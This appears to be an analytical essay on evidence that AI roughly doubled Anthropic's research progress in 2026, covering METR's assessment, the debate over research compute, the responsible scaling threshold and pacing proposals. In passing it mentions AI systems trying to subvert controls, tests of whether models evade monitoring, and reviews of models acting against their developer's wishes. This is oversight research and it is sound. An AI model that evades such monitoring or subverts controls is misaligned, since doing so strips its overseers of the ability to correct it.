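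Toby Ord, who distinguished advancements from speed-ups, made the strongest objection to the 1.9 figure. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, which partly answers him, because occasional large runs are part of the normal trend. But a large run can still make a single year look unusually fast. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left in. Outsiders cannot check this, though it may well be true.

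METR also got 1.4 when it compared Anthropic's newest models with the trend for all developers instead of with Anthropic's own past. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Anthropic could also have been catching up. Epoch AI had already found that the field as a whole sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. If Anthropic was slower than its rivals to benefit, its earlier pace was unusually low, which makes its later pace look more dramatic.

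A company that is catching up doesn't bring TAI closer until it passes the leader. Suppose Anthropic was six months behind the leader in October 2025. At 1.9 times its old pace, it gained about 11 months of extra progress over the following year. The first six months of that only closed the gap, leaving five months of progress that the leader would not have made anyway. The frontier would then have moved about 1.4 times as fast as before, which matches METR's figure from the wider comparison.

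All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much. Using OpenAI's data, Naam found that the length of real research tasks the company's agents could reliably finish grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. But the index can also miss progress. METR noted that mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even though AI had begun to solve famous open problems.

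The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. The combined evidence makes a real speed-up very likely. Its size is less certain, and for the frontier as a whole, a factor of 1.4 is about as plausible as 1.9.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and called the figure substantially uncertain. Progress was 90% faster than before, so AI would account for 72 percentage points of that, and would alone have made progress about 1.72 times as fast.

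METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. The obvious one was faster growth in training compute, which METR was confident had not happened. A burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long.

The timing also fits, since the change began in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas, and one said that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 but about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. It could not yet make highly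 significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Each of these observations is weak. Many things happened at Anthropic in October 2025, and people who have just started using a powerful tool tend to credit it. Ruling out alternatives works only if the list is complete, and Tadepalli later argued that it was not. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who knows the hidden evidence, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But he also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

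### The jump that Anthropic credited to people

Anthropic had given a very different explanation for a large jump when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On the company's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. At the old pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were a generation older. Anthropic admitted that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. The company had some reason to prefer this account, since its safety policy sets a threshold for progress driven by AI, but it gave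 outside reviewers more detail.

The two explanations are compatible if AI's contribution grew during the year. Two months at the old pace would have added 2.6 points, so the jump added about 5.4 extra points, or four months of progress at that pace. Over the whole year Anthropic gained about 11 extra months. If people caused all of the jump, AI can account for at most about 60% of the year's extra progress, even if it accounted for 80% of the speed-up by October. METR itself thought that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

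Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about where the old trend would have put it. This suggests that something specific to Mythos, such as its size, caused much of the jump, and gives Ord's objection some support. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's scores kept rising quickly over the next six months.

### What staff report

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than a doubled rate of progress would suggest. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In April, 130 people answered a similar poll about Mythos Preview, and their average answer was about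 4 times.

METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

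It's also unclear what people mean by "12 times as productive". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt offered one precise meaning for the April figure. Under that definition, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55.

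To compare these figures with the speed of progress, one can write the relationship roughly as

speed of progress = uplift^e

where e measures how strongly progress responds to more productive researchers. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the 4 its staff reported. An uplift of 40 that doubles progress implies that e is 0.19. Greenblatt estimated that a genuine uplift of 4 would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, so his e is 0.40.

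An uplift of 12 would make progress 1.6 times as fast with Anthropic's value, or 2.7 times as fast with Greenblatt's. METR estimated AI's contribution at 1.72. So either the employees are right and research responds to extra labour about as weakly as Anthropic thought, or Greenblatt is right about research and the true uplift is about 4, a third of what employees say. People's record of judging their own speed favours the second explanation. In his July note for METR, Kwa also guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development, and thought this could happen within about a year.

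### The extra experiments

On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR had credited AI with progress that came from computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which goes into the final training of models, but not in research compute, which goes into experiments. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them.

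Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much research compute as it otherwise would have. Progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

If K is 2, labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, whatever the value of K. METR's 80% covers both, so AI's own share is 0.55 × 80% = 44% and compute's is 36%. The other 20% is still due to whatever other factors METR had in mind.

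The calculation assumes that extra computing power costs the same per unit however much the company buys. Tadepalli acknowledges that this is probably false, since extra chips have to come from new purchases or from training and serving customers. Allowing for rising costs takes one more step. The progress gained from one more unit of compute, E, is proportional to K^0.55 × E^(−0.55). If the cost of one more unit rises in proportion to E^η, the company should keep adding compute until the two match, which gives

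E = K^(0.55 / (0.55 + η))

If the cost doesn't rise, η is zero and compute grows as much as uplift does. The table shows what happens if each doubling of compute makes the next unit more expensive.

| Cost of the next unit when compute doubles | Extra compute if uplift is 2.5 | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 times | 55% | 44% |
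| 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli concluded that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI system. In the table, the 80% is AI's share of the gain from labour and compute. Its share of the whole speed-up is 64%, unless there were no other causes. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

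METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic had been slow to move computing power into research. But it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier companies were not constantly reviewing how they divide their compute. Or labour could matter much more than the formula implies. With exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI's share would be 72%. But Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

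It is harder to say whether Anthropic really gave its researchers that much more computing power. One of them told METR that they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Tadepalli reads this as a sign of how much compute matters, but it may also mean that compute has not kept up with uplift, which would support METR's view. Kwa estimates that research compute was already tripling every year, so matching an uplift of 2.5 would require it to grow more than sevenfold in a single year. Anthropic probably had the money, since Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year. But serving the customers who bring in that revenue uses the same chips as research.

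The size of the speed-up offers a rough check. If research accounts for half of AI progress, as before, it has to run 2.44 times as fast for AI and the compute that came with it to make progress 1.72 times as fast. That requires an uplift of about 5 if research compute stayed on its old trend, but only 2.4 if compute rose in step. The lower figure is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code in the spring. This supports Tadepalli only modestly, because uplift had probably risen by October.

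Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and includes a first snapshot. Regularly publishing separate figures for experiments and final training would settle much of this dispute.

METR and Tadepalli may agree on what happened and differ only in how they assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, then without AI the company would have lost the gain from both, so AI is responsible for the full 80% compared with that case. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted this way. His 44% is AI's share if credit is split between AI and the chips, like the Shapley shares for the writer and the funder.

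If research compute were held to its old trend, an uplift of 2.4 would make research about 1.6 times as fast. AI progress, including METR's other causes, would be about 1.5 times as fast as before instead of 1.9. Limiting research compute in this way would therefore remove nearly half of the speed-up. Tadepalli draws the same conclusion and thinks his result strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

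### What a doubled rate does to the arrival date

After one year at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models are about 11 months ahead of where they would have been. How much earlier this makes TAI arrive depends mostly on what happens next. The table assumes that TAI was ten years away at the old pace in October 2025, and shows how much earlier it arrives if the frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 1.4.

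| What happens after October 2026 | Speed-up of 1.9 | Speed-up of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old pace | 11 months earlier | 5 months earlier |
| Progress stays at the new pace | 4.7 years earlier | 2.9 years earlier |
| The pace doubles every year | 7 years earlier | 6.6 years earlier |

Choosing between 1.9 and 1.4 matters much less than choosing between the rows. For the pace to keep doubling, AI would have to speed up its own improvement repeatedly.

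Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when that would happen. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in other inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition is

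a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when existing algorithms get 1% better, b is the percentage change in that flow when models get 1% more capable, and c is the percentage change in model capability when algorithms get 1% better. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product b × c, which measures how much AI helps its own development, has to make up the difference. If a is 0.4, for example, b × c must be more than 0.6.

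Full automation of research would not guarantee this. In this model, progress could still slow if ideas became harder to find faster than the machines doing the research improved. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion".

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They calculated a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents were launched, based on the uplift that engineers reported. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. So the loop did not seem strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger, and they did not rule out that it would reach the threshold soon. Engineers' own reports of uplift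 tend to be too high, so the true figure may be lower still.

They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, later went through the loop step by step in *Updates from METR report*. He thought better models were producing more research labour than he had expected, and that AI was therefore closer to fully automating research. He changed his view only slightly on whether more labour produces much more progress when compute is fixed. The new evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the milder view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

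Tadepalli's argument also bears on whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require it to continue without more compute. If Anthropic needed far more research compute to double its pace, the feedback loop is weaker than the doubling makes it look. The acceleration could still continue for as long as revenue from better models pays for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop through the economy. That loop is likely to run more slowly because it depends on electricity supplies and how fast factories can make chips. METR saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the assessment.

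A fast loop also might not bring TAI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code for AI research, from the broad abilities that would change the economy. AI could improve quickly at the narrow ones and slowly at the broad ones. Anthropic's index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, which are closer to the narrow abilities. Someone who defines TAI by its effects on society should therefore expect its date to shift less than the index suggests.

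How much forecasters changed their timelines depended on what they had expected. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, had already assumed that the pace of research would double in early 2027, so the doubling came only a few months earlier than it projected. thezvi, who had been expecting rapid acceleration, barely changed his forecast.

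## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven progress

Anthropic has to decide whether to act on a speed-up in AI progress, because its responsible scaling policy ties certain precautions to a doubling of the rate of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that it had not reached that threshold. In November it said that it had, though it based this on what it expected to happen next.

### What has to double

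The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", by which it means a faster rate of progress, not an earlier arrival of TAI.

Anthropic counts the second threshold as reached if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, both "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

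The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple. In 2025, Anthropic used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms, and estimated growth of about 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one, or roughly a thousandfold. In its current policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth as its example of an ordinary year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. If the example is close to the recent pace, the 2025 rule required more than three times that pace.

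The threshold also depends on whether progress or researchers' productivity has to double. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress, and said that this did not significantly change the policy. But its staff were already reporting a productivity uplift of about 4x, well past a doubling. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40x, while Greenblatt's figures imply about 6x.

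### What happens at the threshold

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects and log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans to test Claude's tendencies systematically and to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways past its safeguards. It will report on all this publicly, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

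Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry. For example, it says developers should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Before February 2026, it had committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

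The plan does not require Anthropic to slow down, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's review of the February version, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic had launched the planned security projects by April, well before it said it had met the threshold. Meeting the threshold therefore seems to have required the company to do little beyond what it was already doing.

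### Whether Anthropic had reached it

The dispute began in February, when Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the flaws in the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

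Anthropic said in its August report, which covered its models as of 15 July, that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

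In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 in October, when it had much better evidence. A rule with a sharp cut-off at two therefore leaves the decision to judgement, and "less than a factor of 2" gave readers little idea of how close the judgement was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

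METR's estimate of 1.9 for October is also close to double, but it is relative to Anthropic's earlier pace. The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would have reached without AI's help. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one. In that case, Anthropic was moving about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI, and doubling the pace without AI would take 2.36 times the old pace. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share was only 44%, and the extra research compute counts as a separate cause, the 1.6 figure falls to about 1.3.

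According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. This is reasonable if "around twice" the earlier pace is close enough, or if expected progress counts.

Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing, relying on expected progress. On 26 October it warned investors that it might notice a significant speed-up only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one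 is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to count expected progress is that test scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it has finished. If it takes six months of scores to confirm that progress has doubled, the company has gained six extra months' worth of progress before the rule applies. But outsiders can check test scores more easily than private forecasts, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

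### Publication as acceleration

Anthropic told METR that it had cut the evidence from the October assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company was treating publication as a cause of faster progress, as some alignment researchers do when they withhold their results.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani. He accepted that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

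His argument is weaker if the concern is when TAI arrives. A roadmap from the leading company mainly helps the companies behind it, and a company that is catching up doesn't move the frontier until it passes the leader. Publication could still bring TAI forward by making the leader hurry, or by helping a rival that has more chips or better ideas. Competitors already learned the most encouraging fact when METR published its conclusions that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and that heavy use of AI was probably the main reason. The omitted details might save them weeks or months of experiments, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how many. Protecting a commercial lead is a simpler reason for the cuts, and both reasons may be sincere.

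The limits on what METR could discuss clearly make outside checking harder. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important. Among other things, it could not discuss Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would perform, so readers can't check the kind of evidence behind the company's decision of 10 November. Tadepalli had to use economic theory to argue that research compute explained much of the speed-up, although METR's staff had seen internal data on computing power.

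In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against its wishes in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to cut or veto the review but removed nothing. This fits its explanation that it made cuts elsewhere to guard information about speed, though the comparison is imperfect because these reviewers had seen only the internal risk report and had less to reveal.

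The evidence could be shared beyond METR without being published. thezvi wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. A government body could then check the conclusions, and competitors would not learn the details as long as it kept them secret. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is not a reason to keep the evidence from regulators.

### Amodei's call to slow down

METR was still working at Anthropic when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*) so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed.

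Agreeing to slow down is much easier than agreeing on how to do it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing, or choosing how fast development goes, from a pause, which stops development and later lets it resume. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that pacing wouldn't bring.

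Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The delays would probably change the arrival of TAI very little. If the field makes up half to two thirds of lost time, as Christiano guessed, a six-week delay by the leader delays the field by two to three weeks, or less if a rival overtakes the leader. The effect of the waiting rule depends on how much better each new model is at research. If a new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets progress back by about a day and a half, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by six to nine days. The main benefit would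 be time to test each model before it helps build the next one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule, and it kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because its October filing disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing makes the delay more credible but does not replace an outside audit.

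### What a pacing agreement could measure

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve and explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself.

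The main problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

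A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 17 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, and such a limit would have missed nearly all of it.

Companies could also deliberately evade a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI progress.

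A limit on pretraining alone could also create an overhang. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. They would then make a larger jump when the limit ended, so the limit would delay TAI by less time than it lasted.

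Kaplan would combine several measures. He wants to track models' scores after all their training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up research. He also wants auditors inside companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but Anthropic and METR struggled to measure the speed-up even with months of access to internal data.

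Computing power may be easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and cap the share that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting the share from 64%, the starting point in their example, to 15% would make research about half as fast, if the cut fell evenly on experiments. Two years at that speed would delay research by a year, so their estimate is plausible if the cap lasts that long and every frontier company obeys it.

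### Tracking how much research AI does

In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader set of metrics. Some track how much research AI does, using tests of its research skills, staff surveys, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Others track whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. For example, companies would record how often AI systems try to subvert controls or help make high-stakes decisions.

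Chan and colleagues recommend starting with the figures companies can collect most easily, such as headcount and how computing power is divided. They propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would answer much of McCandlish's concern about a roadmap. But with so few frontier companies, a competitor might be able to work out one company's figures from the total.

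Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no metric matches automation or its effects perfectly, and recommend combining metrics. Surveys take little effort, but METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Controlled trials are better but take much more effort, and METR's second trial lost many of the tasks that programmers least wanted to do without AI. The division of computing power seems the most useful measure of acceleration, because the dispute between METR and Tadepalli depends on it and an auditor could check it.

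In September, Anthropic published some figures of this kind, including the share of its research work that Claude leads. That share had reached 26% by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It does not convert easily into a speed-up. If that 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, they would work at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helped with most of the rest, but supervising the work it led still took people time.

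Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. It called this a conservative estimate, since some safety work depends more on people than on chips. Without a shared method of counting, another company could report a higher share by defining safety more broadly.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 forecasters how likely AI was to speed up its own development, and which test results would change their minds. Eight had experience forecasting AI, and ten were "superforecasters" with very accurate records on other subjects. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold speed-up, measured against the baseline Anthropic used at the time.

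The AI experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. They would have learned much less from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. So the month-long test would settle most of the groups' disagreement about the speed-up, which makes it a promising early warning for a policy that counts expected progress.

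The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave each of several extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in one year, a median chance of over 18%, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5%. They still disagreed when assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly. Two people can therefore agree that a company has passed its threshold but disagree about whether it needs to do anything.

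The percentages are rough because there were only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR called the results only suggestive. Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 has not settled the main question either. Even if Anthropic's earlier pace matched the 2018 to 2024 pace, and the whole frontier moved as fast as Anthropic did, a year at 1.9 times that pace would have to be followed by a year at 4.1 times to average three times that pace over the two years.
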